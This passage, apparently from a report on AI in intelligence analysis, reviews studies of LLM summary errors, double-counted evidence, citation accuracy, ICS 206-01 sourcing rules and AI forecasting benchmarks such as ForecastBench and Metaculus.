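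Yet across the three main disasters, the machine reports reproduced only 5.4–11.0% of the figures in official reports from the same day. The posts contained 85–90% of the numbers in the machine reports, so the models had not invented most of them. But the posts contained at most 14–20% of the official figures, and when Kumar checked 25 of those matches by hand, only four were the same fact. An intelligence draft could likewise have a plausible paragraph under every heading but lack most of the important numbers because nobody had collected them. The machine reports were also consistently worse at stating their date and issuing authority.

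Summaries can also lose caveats. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) compared Japanese YouTube transcripts before and after compression and found that compression tended to remove conversational expressions of doubt. Formal expressions of doubt increased in some conditions, but not enough to offset the loss. This is worrying for intercepted calls, in which people seldom speak formally, because a summary could easily turn "I think he said Thursday" into "Thursday".

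A model may also broaden a claim, for instance by turning a fuel shortage in two battalions into a shortage across A's army. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) found that many models overgeneralised when they summarised research, and that asking them for faithful summaries made this worse. Summaries by Anthropic's Claude models did not differ significantly from the original texts in how broadly they generalised. Telling a model to be accurate is therefore a poor safeguard, at least for the models tested, and an agency would do better to measure how often each model it considers makes this error.

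### When three reports are really one

Circular reporting happens when several reports repeat one source and look like independent confirmation. Bayes' rule shows how much damage it can do. Suppose an analyst starts with a 20% probability that A is preparing an attack, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. A report then arrives that is three times as likely to appear if A is preparing an attack as if it is not, so it triples the odds. Three independent reports of this kind multiply the odds by 27:

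0.25 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 6.75, and 6.75 / (1 + 6.75) ≈ 87%

If the second and third reports only repeat the first, they would have appeared whether or not the first was true, and they add nothing:

0.25 × 3 = 0.75, and 0.75 / (1 + 0.75) ≈ 43%

In Directive 203's terms, the mistake turns "unlikely" into "very likely". Each sentence of the draft could still be accurate and have a working citation.

Strong models combine related reports well when the prompt states how the reports are related. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) tested models on 2,976 invented cases, each with two sources and three reports from each source. The prompt stated how reliable the reports were and how closely those from one source depended on each other, so the correct probability could be calculated exactly. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave answers very close to it. Claude Haiku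 5.5, a smaller model running without extended reasoning, gave three copies of one report the weight of about 2.9 independent reports. With that weighting, a model would put the chance that A is preparing an attack at about 86% instead of 43%.

Telling a model to count each source once does not always improve its answers. Three officials who attended the same meeting share a source, but each may add something. Shao and colleagues varied this overlap and found that three agreeing reports could be worth 3, 1.7, 1.3 or 1 independent reports. The count-once instruction improved Haiku's answers when the reports overlapped fully. But when the reports shared only a label and their errors were independent, it raised the typical error of Opus and Sol from almost zero to about 21 percentage points.

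Analysts seldom know how much their reports overlap, and rewording makes the overlap harder to see. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) gave models news reports of 80 false claims about invented people. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 76% of the claims after three identical reports and all of them after three differently worded ones. A note that the copies came from one wire story reduced its belief but had no significant effect on two smaller models, phi4 and Llama 3.2. These are not the newest models, and they could not check the claims against anything they knew. Still, a system that translates and summarises reports before comparing them will tend to turn identical copies into differently worded ones.

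Adding agents does not remove the problem if they all read the same material. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents that shared a feed accepted a rumour more than half the time, whether they decided by majority vote or left the decision to a judge with access to the original material. The paper suggests recording which fragments support each conclusion and which connections an agent added. An analyst could then trace three confirmations of A's plans to the one official who started them.

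### Citations that exist but do not support the claim

Early chatbots often made up references. A 2023 test by Walters and Wilder found that 55% of GPT-3.5's citations and 18% of GPT-4's were entirely fabricated, as summarised in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026). Research agents can now do much better. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) checked 4,863 citations by biomedical agents and found that only 0.7% were fabricated, although one model did far worse than the others. But 15.9% of the real citations pointed to a paper that did not support the claim. At that rate, a draft with 40 citations would contain about six that lead to real documents but do not support the claims they are cited for.

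An intelligence agency can largely prevent invented references by using ordinary software to check that each report number exists. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) warns that a model connected to a database may still corrupt the references it passes on. A safer design has the model output a short label for each passage instead of copying the report number, and other software then fills in the reference. Neither measure shows whether a cited report supports the sentence that cites it.

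People misquote sources too. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026) cites a manual check of academic papers that estimated a 25.4% error rate, including 11.9% with major errors. The definitions differ too much for a direct comparison with the agents, but a fair test of a drafting tool would compare it with human analysts.

Automated checks also need testing. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) re-examined the reference lists of 50 survey papers after a first version reported that 17% of references were fabricated. Most of those apparent fabrications came from faulty extraction, and the corrected rate was about 0.14%. Analysts would soon ignore a checker that raised so many false alarms.

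NSA researchers are working on a way to check whether a summary agrees with its sources. Software extracts the people, places and relationships from both texts. It then turns each statement in one text into a question, has a model answer it from the other, and flags answers that differ. This might catch a draft that reports a discussion as a plan, but it cannot catch a false report that the draft repeats faithfully or a report that the search never found.

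None of these measurements used classified reporting, where the error rates could be higher or lower. Raw reports often follow a standard format and describe their sources, which should make some errors less likely than with social media posts. But they also contain code names, fragments of conversation and deliberate lies, and commercial models were trained on little similar text. The kinds of error found so far probably apply to classified reports better than the percentages do. An agency could measure its own rates by having analysts check a random sample of drafts sentence by sentence and search separately for omitted reports.

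### Checking the draft and handing it over

Before the analyst sees the draft, another model may compare it with the tradecraft standards, as the CIA plans. *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026) tested a similar idea on reports about computer security alerts. Its system, MESSALA, scored the reports against a checklist based on what experienced practitioners look for, and its scores were closer to those practitioners' views than the scores from existing LLM methods. A model with a checklist can find that an assessment of A gives no alternative explanation for the troop movements, but it is harder for the model to judge whether an alternative is a serious one. The drafting and checking models may also miss the same problems if they are similar.

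A draft can pass such a check and still fall short of finished intelligence. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of the research, criticises the field for treating the two as the same. One system it covers produced reports with 96% citation accuracy, but in another evaluation no model wrote reports that analysts would accept on complex questions about who was behind a cyberattack.

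An analyst who receives only the draft and its citations can check what the draft says but will struggle to find what it leaves out. If the tool also listed its searches and the reports that ranked just below the cut-off, the analyst would have somewhere to look for the missing twelfth report, though busy analysts might not use the list.

### Citing AI under ICS 206-01

On 2 December 2024, ODNI signed Intelligence Community Standard (ICS) 206-01, which sets rules for how analysts cite publicly available information (such as news articles), commercially available information (such as satellite images), and open-source intelligence, which comes only from those two. It also includes rules for AI. Federal News Network reported that it replaced a 2017 version that was not public. The standard applies to purely open-source reports and to all-source assessments that use such material.

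According to a guide by Pangea Research, the standard treats an AI tool as a source, so the citation must let a reader judge how far to trust the tool. Zubic's checklist in *ICS 206–01* includes the tool's name, its performance figures, the origin of its training data, and the model version and settings. Babel Street's *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT* reproduces an example from the standard that names an invented chatbot platform and gives the full prompt, so a reader can see what the analyst asked for. The prompt requests a formal report on Beijing with citations from *National Geographic*. But the example, as Babel Street quotes it, gives no model version and does not show whether *National Geographic* supports what the chatbot wrote.

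The Naval Postgraduate School's *Citation Guide* tells students not to cite generative AI as a source of reliable information, and to find and cite credible sources instead. Analysts can follow both rules by citing the tool for the work it did and the original documents for the facts. Citing the tool in place of the documents is dangerous because it makes an unsupported claim look sourced.

Two other requirements are relevant to circular reporting and lost evidence. When a data provider is not the original source, the citation should state who created the data, where it is hosted and any changes made to it. When a fast-changing source helped shape a product's conclusions, the agency must keep a record of it for at least one year after issuing the product. A reviewer could therefore still see a social media post about A's troop trains after it was deleted.

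The standard, ICS 206-01, covers only public and commercial information, so it does not apply to a model's summary of secret intercepts. The parent directive, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires agencies to report new types of source that do not fit its citation fields, so that officials can consider further guidance. Jason Barrett, the Intelligence Community's open-source executive, called ICS 206-01 "the first of several updates" in GovCIO Media & Research's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence*.

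### Repeating and auditing the analysis

Citing a prompt is often not enough to let a reviewer recreate the text, because the same prompt can produce different answers. Software usually picks each token partly at random, and one different word early on can change everything after it. Even when the software always takes the most probable token, tiny rounding differences between runs can change which of two nearly tied tokens it picks. Developers may also update a model without changing its name. Kumar could give only the dates of the DeepSeek updates because the company offered no permanent version label. The agency's files change too, so a search on Friday will include reports that had not arrived on Monday.

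Shao and colleagues dealt with this by archiving all 57,600 responses from the commercial models, so that others can repeat the analysis without querying the models again. An intelligence agency could similarly store the prompt, the model version and settings, the searches, the passages they returned, the output and the analyst's changes for each draft. A reviewer could then see what went into the draft, though not necessarily regenerate it. The U.S. Code's *Title 50 War and National Defense* already calls for policies on how to audit intelligence agencies' models and what documents to give the auditors.

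The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* goes further and proposes making the record itself the main product, in place of the finished report. Each piece of information would carry its source, the system action that found it and the decisions analysts made about it. Analysts' judgments would stay as first recorded, so the agency could score them once the outcome was known. The essay is by practitioners who are building such a system and so have an interest in the idea, and they acknowledge that they have yet to demonstrate it over a long track record. A record this complete would also show which secret sources support which judgments, which would make it more useful to a foreign spy than most of the reports it describes.

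They also warn that a model's account of its own reasoning is not a reliable record of why it reached a conclusion. This is a problem for one of the NSA journal's prototypes, which suggests security classifications for documents line by line. It prompts the model to write out its reasoning and cite the guidance it used, so that users can trace its logic. The written reasoning may help a reviewer find the right rule, but the stored searches and passages are better evidence of what information the model had.

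## How a model estimates the probability of an event

An assessment of whether country A will attack country B needs a probability as well as cited facts. An LLM will give a probability immediately if asked, but a single quick answer tends to be less accurate than the model is capable of. Companies and university researchers have therefore built systems that make models search for evidence and forecast several times, and then combine the forecasts.

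One of the most accurate belongs to the company Cassi AI, which explained its design to Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds for *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* in January 2026. Superforecasters are people with a proven record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments. Cassi's system had five steps:

1. It generates sub-questions and search queries.
2. It retrieves current material from the web and filters it for relevance and date.
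3. Several models make forecasts. In the version described, these were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.
4. Another LLM analyses their reasoning and produces a final forecast.
5. If a prediction platform covers the question and its price differs a lot from the forecast, an LLM reviews the forecast and may change it.

People set the price in step 5 by trading contracts that pay out if the event happens, so the price works as a crowd's estimate of the probability. By July 2026 Cassi had refined how the system gathers and organises information but kept the overall design, according to *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

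### Scoring a forecast

To find out whether a step helps, developers compare forecasts made with and without it. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes:

BS = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Always forecasting 50% scores 0.25.

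Forecasters can't expect to improve their score by exaggerating. If the chance of an attack is 70%, a forecast of 70% scores 0.21 on average (0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49). Raising the forecast to 90% to sound decisive worsens the average to 0.25, the same as a forecast of 50%. Small differences in the score can matter a great deal. Being 10 percentage points away from the true probability on every question raises the average score by only 0.01, and so does being 50 points away on one question in 25 and exactly right on the rest.

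Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Suppose a forecaster gives 20 possible attacks a 70% chance, and 14 happen, and gives another 20 a 30% chance, and 6 happen. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated and have a Brier score of 0.21 (lower is better). Someone who gave all 40 a 50% chance would also be perfectly calibrated, since 20 happened, but would score 0.25 and give officials no idea which attacks to prepare for. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) found that, of four AI agents that forecast events from late 2025, the one running xAI's Grok 4.20 was the best calibrated and the least accurate. They compare it to a meteorologist who forecasts London's average chance of rain every day.

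### What each step adds

Bastani and colleagues report a measurement for only one of Cassi's steps, the review against market prices. Two other studies tested similar steps. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compares 38 prompts on four models from 2024.

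| Step | Comparison | Change in Brier score (minus is better) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start from a base rate | Prompt asking for one, against a plain prompt | −0.011, possibly chance | Schoenegger and colleagues |
| Split up the event | Prompt asking for this, against a plain prompt | +0.007, possibly chance | Schoenegger and colleagues |
| Search | Best search method, against none | −0.009 | Alur and colleagues |
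| Forecast several times | Average of ten forecasts, against one | −0.004 | Alur and colleagues |
| Have an LLM combine the forecasts | Without new searches, against the plain average | +0.003 | Alur and colleagues |
| Have an LLM combine the forecasts | With new searches, against the plain average | −0.002 | Alur and colleagues |
| Review against the market price | With the review, against without | almost −0.01 | Bastani and colleagues |
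| Correct for underconfidence | Corrected average, against uncorrected | −0.006 | Alur and colleagues |

The gains cannot simply be added up, because the studies used different models and questions and the steps overlap.

### From the question to the evidence

Someone must first make the question precise enough to score. One question in the test by Liptay and colleagues asked whether Nigeria's university lecturers would declare a new national strike of at least a week between 15 October and 31 December 2025. The lecturers had already begun a two-week strike on 13 October. An agent running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote at the start that a strike from before 15 October would not count. A few steps later, it wrote as if the current strike had settled the question, then corrected itself.

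Expert forecasters who reviewed the same agent's worst forecasts found a related mistake. The agent sometimes argued that the most extreme version of an event was unlikely and then lowered its probability for a milder version too. For A and B, a model might judge a full invasion unlikely and then underestimate the probability of a border raid, even though the question counts raids as attacks.

The next step is to find a base rate, which is how often events of this kind have happened in comparable cases. If 4 of 80 comparable troop build-ups led to an attack within 90 days, the base rate is 5%. The forecaster then adjusts it for what is different this time. Cassi's published outline has no separate step for finding a base rate, although a sub-question could ask for one. The evidence that this step helps LLMs is weak. A prompt that sounds rigorous can even make forecasts worse. When Schoenegger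 and colleagues told models to use Bayesian reasoning, the forecasts became more extreme and the Brier score worsened by 0.030.

A base rate can also keep a forecast too low after circumstances change. The Opus agent gave a 30% chance that Brazil's lower house would pass a bill on the circular economy by the end of 2025, mainly because the house had repeatedly scheduled a vote and never held it. But Brazil was about to host the COP30 climate summit, which gave the government a reason to want the bill passed. None of the agent's 17 searches mentioned the summit or the climate. The house passed the bill 12 days before the summit opened. In a second run, the agent found information about the summit but still gave only a 35% chance.

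The answers to sub-questions can be combined to calculate a probability. Suppose there is a 40% chance that A calls up its reservists, and a 50% chance that it attacks if it does. Multiplying these gives 20%, but that leaves out the chance that A attacks without calling them up. If there is a 10% chance of an attack when A does not call them up, the total is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 26%. An LLM can do this arithmetic easily, but it can also leave out a way that war could start without anyone noticing. Sub-questions may be more useful for guiding searches, which is how Cassi uses them. The prompt that Schoenegger and colleagues tested did not involve any searching, so its poor result is not evidence against this use.

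Search matters most when the news is changing quickly. In August 2025, Alur and colleagues ran their system on prediction markets that were still open, so the answers could not have leaked. On the 64 markets that soon closed, it scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without (lower is better). Without search, it did much worse than if it had always answered 50%.

A model also tends to forecast better when it chooses each search after reading the results of the last one. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, found that running all the searches at once reduced overall accuracy nearly as much as not searching at all. Giving the model a prepared file may also make its forecasts worse. In the test by Liptay and colleagues, Opus 4.6 scored 0.131 when it did its own research and a worse 0.153 when it used research summaries from another system,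 although the other three models changed little. An analyst who gives a model a fixed folder of reports on A could therefore be making its forecast less accurate.

### Combining several forecasts

Two runs of the same system can produce very different probabilities. Murphy ran a system five times on whether the website WorldAtlas would show the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. In one run, the estimate dropped to 5% because attempts to rename places usually fail. It rose to 65% after the system found President Trump's order and Google's change of label, then fell to 28% after it found that WorldAtlas used fixed images that take years to update. The other four runs did not find this detail, and the site did not make the change in time.

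Averaging reduces the error from such accidents. If three runs give 60%, 70% and 80% and the event happens, their Brier scores are 0.16, 0.09 and 0.04, which average 0.097. The averaged forecast, 70%, scores 0.09. The reduction always equals the average squared distance of the forecasts from their mean, here 0.007, so averaging identical forecasts does not improve the score.

This makes it worth combining different models as well as repeated runs of one. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, looked for the best combination of five forecasts on 113 questions. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model alone, but leaving it out worsened the combined forecast the most, because its forecasts differed more from the others. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were nearly interchangeable. The sample is small, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. Still,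 Cassi may have had less variety than it could have, because it paired two OpenAI models.

Cassi then has an LLM study the forecasters' reasoning. Alur and colleagues found that an LLM that only read the forecasts did worse than a plain average because it gave too much weight to outliers. An LLM did better when it identified the disagreements, searched for facts to settle them and changed the average only when it was highly confident. It is unclear which of these two methods Cassi's step resembles more.

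Its market-price step would be harder for an intelligence agency to copy. Market prices reflect a lot of other people's research, which helps explain why the review adds so much. But a secret question about A has no public price, and any market on a war between A and B would reflect only what traders know. An agency could use its own staff's forecasts instead, if enough staff forecast regularly.

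### Pooling the odds and sharpening the result

Many systems average odds instead of probabilities. Odds are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not, so 60%, 70% and 80% become 1.5, 2.33 and 4. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the cube root:

(1.5 × 2.33 × 4)^(1/3) ≈ 2.41, and 2.41 / (1 + 2.41) ≈ 71%

This is almost the same as the plain average of 70%. The two methods differ more when one forecast is extreme. For forecasts of 50%, 50% and 99%, the plain average is 66%, while pooling the odds gives 82%. The higher figure is an improvement if the third forecast is based on decisive evidence, but a serious error if it is based on a misreading of a report.

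Some systems then sharpen the result, which means moving it away from 50%. Raising the pooled odds to the power 1.5 gives:

2.41^1.5 ≈ 3.74, and 3.74 / (1 + 3.74) ≈ 79%

In *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks*, Matthew Martin (2026) applied the same exponent, 1.5, to forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, whose members won a US government tournament. The sharpened forecasts were better than the alternatives at separating events that happened from events that did not. However, the accuracy measure depended only on how the forecasts ranked the events, which sharpening does not change, so the result is not evidence for 1.5 in particular.

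One reason to sharpen an average is that the forecasters know different things. Suppose three analysts each start at 50% and move to 70% after reading a different, independent report. Someone who had read all three reports would multiply the odds, 2.33 × 2.33 × 2.33 ≈ 12.7, and get 93%. If all three analysts had read the same report, the answer would stay at 70%. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) turns this idea into a general model, in which the most likely amount of sharpening needed rises with the diversity of the forecasters' information. Ten runs of one model searching the same files share most of their information, so this argument gives little reason to sharpen their average.

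The other justification is that LLMs' past forecasts have been underconfident. Alur and colleagues found that LLMs hedged towards 50%, for example by giving 60% where 85% would have been right. Their correction, with an exponent of about 1.73, produced the gain of 0.006 in the table. When they instead learned the correction from a different set of questions, only a little over half of that gain remained. Newer models may hedge less. Murphy found that recalibration made no significant difference to a system based on the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Cassi omits recalibration because it finds current models broadly well calibrated already.

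An agency should therefore sharpen only if its own record on similar questions shows that events given a 70% chance happen more than 70% of the time. For wars, such a record would take years to build. Sharpening also makes a forecast worse if it is on the wrong side of 50%. An exponent of 1.5 turns 40% into 35%, and if the attack then happens, the Brier score rises from 0.36 to 0.42.

### From a number to a word

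The forecast still has to be converted to one of the terms in Directive 203, which loses information. For example, both 58% and 78% are "likely". A reader who takes "likely" to mean the middle of its range, 67.5%, is 9.5 points away from a forecast of 58%. If 58% was right, this error raises the Brier score by 0.009 on average, about as much as Cassi's market-price review lowers it. The term can also depend on the exponent. The pooled forecast above is 79%, or "likely", with an exponent of 1.5, but 82%, or "very likely", with 1.73.

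When an LLM uses a word such as "likely" to express a probability, a human reader may take it to mean a different probability. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) compared models with 123 people on 17 expressions. GPT-4's estimates differed significantly from people's for 12 of them. Its median differed from theirs by 15 percentage points for "likely" and 10 for "unlikely", but matched for "almost certain" and "about even". GPT-4's median for "we doubt" also changed by 40 points when the prompt was in Chinese.

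*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) tested 19 models on 11 expressions of probability and compared the results with an older summary of 20 studies of human readers. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did, but generally gave them higher probabilities. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% among the models and 37% among people. The upward shift may be about two percentage points larger for negative words such as "unlikely", but this could be chance. Because of the overall shift, "unlikely" in a model's output may stand for a higher probability than the reader assumes.

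They also gave each model a number, asked for a matching word, and then asked separately what number that word meant. The second number differed from the original by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5, 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5, 15 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 27 for GPT-5.4 nano. Answering 50 every time would have produced a smaller error than GPT-5.4 nano's. Newer models may do better, but an agency does not need to rely on a model to convert numbers into words, because ordinary software can look up the directive's term for a given number. The system can also keep the number for anyone who needs it.

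Reading these words is harder to automate, because reports from other governments use them without the directive's definitions. Belem and colleagues, as summarised by Petridis and colleagues, found that models gave the same expression a higher probability when it described a statement they already treated as true. A model that already rates an attack by A as likely could therefore assign an ally's "probably" a higher probability than the ally intended.

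### What the number does not measure

When a model writes "30%", its internal probabilities are still only for tokens. It might give "30" a probability of 0.5 as the next token, "25" a probability of 0.3 and "35" a probability of 0.2, and none of these is the chance that A attacks. A yes-or-no question has the same problem. After a page of reasoning that ends "so an attack is unlikely", the model might give the token "No" a probability of 0.99, even if the reasoning supports a 25% chance of attack.

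A review by Steyvers and Peters, also summarised by Petridis and colleagues, found that token probabilities were a better guide to whether a model's answer was correct than the confidence the model expressed in words, which tended to be too high. But developers would have to test either measure against real outcomes before treating it as a forecast.

A forecast's probability also does not indicate analytic confidence, since a model can give 50% with good evidence or with none. Agreement between runs does not indicate it either, because ten runs can all give 30% after reading the same unreliable report. Murphy's system comes closer to what an analyst needs because at each step the model records a probability, a separate confidence level, the main evidence on each side and the questions still open. Keeping this record made the forecasts more accurate, but that does not show that the confidence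 levels were right.

An analyst could test the support for a forecast more directly by removing one source and running the system again. If the estimated chance of an attack falls from 60% to 20% without the ministry official's reports, the forecast depends heavily on him, and the analyst's confidence in it should depend on how far the agency trusts him.

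## How accurate AI forecasts are on war and politics

In public tests, the best AI systems now forecast about as accurately as the best human forecasters. But those tests cover elections, interest rates, sport and company news as well as war, and the answers eventually become public. There is much less evidence of their accuracy on questions such as whether one country will attack another.

### The ForecastBench record

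The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), whose president is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test comparing AI systems with superforecasters. It has two types of question, which count equally. Software generates dataset questions from templates and regularly updated data, such as share prices, economic statistics and ACLED, a database of political violence. An example would be whether a country will have more riots than usual next month. Market questions come from prediction platforms such as Polymarket and are often about single events. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) gives the example of whether Ukraine will hold a presidential election before it reaches a ceasefire with Russia.

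*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported that GPT-4.5, the best model tested, had a Brier score of 0.101 (lower is better) and that superforecasters were still ahead. In January 2026 superforecasters led the best AI systems by 0.017 points. Bastani and colleagues equated this gap to about a year of progress and expected AI to catch up in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

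FRI announced in July that several systems had probably caught up with superforecasters. According to *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, Cassi AI's system was the best of them, and systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-value for Cassi was 0.41, meaning that if its system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. The p-values for the other systems were 0.14 to 0.16. These results don't prove that the systems are as accurate as superforecasters, because a noisy sample can hide a real difference.

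Harford reported that by September the typical superforecaster scored 68.9 on ForecastBench's index and the best AI system scored 68.8. Members of the public averaged 62.8, and LLMs without special tuning scored just over 61. The index is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. Harford points out that 68.9 is a lot worse than perfect foresight. However, nobody could score 100, because some events are still undecided when the forecasts are due.

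FRI planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, and Harford said those forecasts were still being collected. On 19 November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) still cited the July announcement as the evidence from ForecastBench.

### The Metaculus tournaments

The forecasting platform Metaculus compares bots with professional forecasters more directly. Ten professionals, whom it calls Pros, answer some of the same questions as the bots during the same months, and the bots cannot see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus compares the Pros' combined forecasts with those of the ten best bots.

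*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026) gives the bot team's score in each season. Zero means the bots and the Pros did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

| Season | Bot team's score | Statistically significant win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
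| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The scale is logarithmic. If the Pros gave the actual outcome of a yes-or-no question a 70% chance, a score of −20 means the bots gave it about 57%, and a score of −0.26 means they gave it 69.8%. The summer result had a p-value of 0.935, so it is no evidence that either team was better.

Four of the ten Pros individually beat every bot in the summer, though in the spring Pros had taken nine of the top ten places. Combining more bots did not help, as a team of all 274 scored −12.08. In the spring, the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots often won by larger margins, according to Metaculus. The bots did better than the Pros on questions with numerical answers and worse on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, though these samples were small.

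AI systems have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to people and bots. According to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), they held five of the top ten places, including first, on 20 August 2026. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that LLMs could not compete with the best human forecasters. De Neufville has since changed that view, but now works with Preseen, a company that sells AI forecasts.

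It is not clear whether AI will become more accurate than trained people. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. They think trained people are already close to the limit that chance puts on accuracy. Only a clear and lasting AI lead would count against their prediction.

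### Objections to the ForecastBench result

The superforecasters answered ForecastBench's questions once, in July 2024, but AI systems keep improving and answering new ones. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and updated their forecasts little, although research has found that teams outperform individuals. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the outcome, but FRI also says the comparison grows less reliable with time.

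FRI adjusts scores for question difficulty. Dominus (2026) reanalyzed ForecastBench's public data in *The Copier Line* and checked whether the superforecasters had an unusual mix of market questions. Correcting for this changed their score on those questions by only 0.0006, but that score is based on just 57 questions and counts for half of their total. Metaculus provides better evidence because its people and bots answer the same questions. In July, Good Judgment praised Metaculus for keeping its human benchmark fresh and cited the Pros' large lead there. The results Metaculus has published since then show almost no lead.

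Another objection is that dataset questions favour software, which can look up figures and calculate base rates quickly. FRI agrees, and considers market questions a better test of human-like judgment in some ways. In July Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on market questions too. Good Judgment replied that many of these questions are also about data, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Dominus found that half of the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so traders considered them almost settled.

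De Neufville argues that judgment matters less than it seems, because people often use it in place of analysis that would take too long. An AI system can do that analysis. Preseen's agent, for example, read official election results in Amharic to answer a question about Ethiopia. Such analysis should help most with conflicts that leave many public records.

### Forecasts that follow the market price

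AI systems may be copying market prices, and this is the objection that matters most for intelligence work. ForecastBench shows forecasters a price for each market question, taken ten days before the forecast is due. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with these prices, and 26 of the 122 matched them exactly, according to FRI figures quoted in Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*.

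Dominus calculated how well a forecaster would score by submitting a market price as the forecast. The scores below are for market questions on ForecastBench's index, where higher is better.

| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| FRI's baseline models without the price | 51.5 |
| FRI's baseline models with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price shown | 70.9 |
| Copying the newer price from the day the forecast is due | 72.3 |
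| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

Without the market price, the baseline models did little better than always answering 50%. These models had no search tools, so the result does not show how a full forecasting system would do without prices. Cassi and the superforecasters both saw the prices and scored higher than they would have by copying them, but their lead could be luck. Dominus tested 527 entries and, after allowing for the number of tests, could not show that any beat the market, while 442 did significantly worse. Dominus describes these 442 as losing to the price they were shown, but the calculation used a newer price, which is harder to beat.

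Alur and colleagues, whose forecasting system was built at Bridgewater, found better evidence that AI can add information that market prices lack. Their system was less accurate than the prices on heavily traded markets, but combining the two was more accurate than using the prices alone. The *Financial Times* tested a different system on US interest rate decisions and found that it did no worse than the market. According to Good Judgment's summary, the system's explanation for one forecast was that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers".

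Secret questions have no prediction-market price, so before relying on a forecasting system to answer them, an agency should test it with these prices removed from both the prompt and the search results.

### Leakage and the Polymarket study

Waiting for new events is slow, so developers often test models on past ones. These tests are vulnerable to leakage, where information about the outcome reaches the model. Its training data may include text written after the event, or its search tool may return an article updated since then. Telling a model to ignore this information does not reliably solve the problem.

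Leakage of later information may have affected some early claims that AI had matched human forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a test on 177 past Metaculus questions in which an LLM scored 0.0934 and the human crowd 0.0952 (lower is better). Wrong dates in Google's index may have let later articles into the LLM's search results. The researchers also applied a statistical correction to the LLM's forecasts but not to the crowd's. Without it, the LLM scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd. Epoch AI notes that ForecastBench avoids leakage through training data because nobody knows the outcomes when the forecasts are made.

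*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, September 2026) tested six models on 3,000 past yes-or-no questions from Polymarket. The models were given only the question and could not search. On questions settled from 30 June 2025 onwards, the four Claude models had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192, where lower is better. Giving every question the same probability, equal to the overall share that ended in "yes", would have scored about 0.216, so the Claude models did only modestly better than this baseline. Newer Claude models did no better than older ones.

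The paper lists three of the four Claude models as having training data from after June 2025, the date meant to rule out leakage, so their training data may have included some of the outcomes. The fourth, Claude Opus 4.1, had the best score, which suggests that leakage did not help the others much.

Only 34 of these questions were about geopolitics. Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 on them and the newer Opus 4.6 scored 0.229. About five confident mistakes could explain the difference, so it is weak evidence about either model's skill. The study also provides little evidence about models that can search, which an agency would probably use.

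### The 2026 Middle East war

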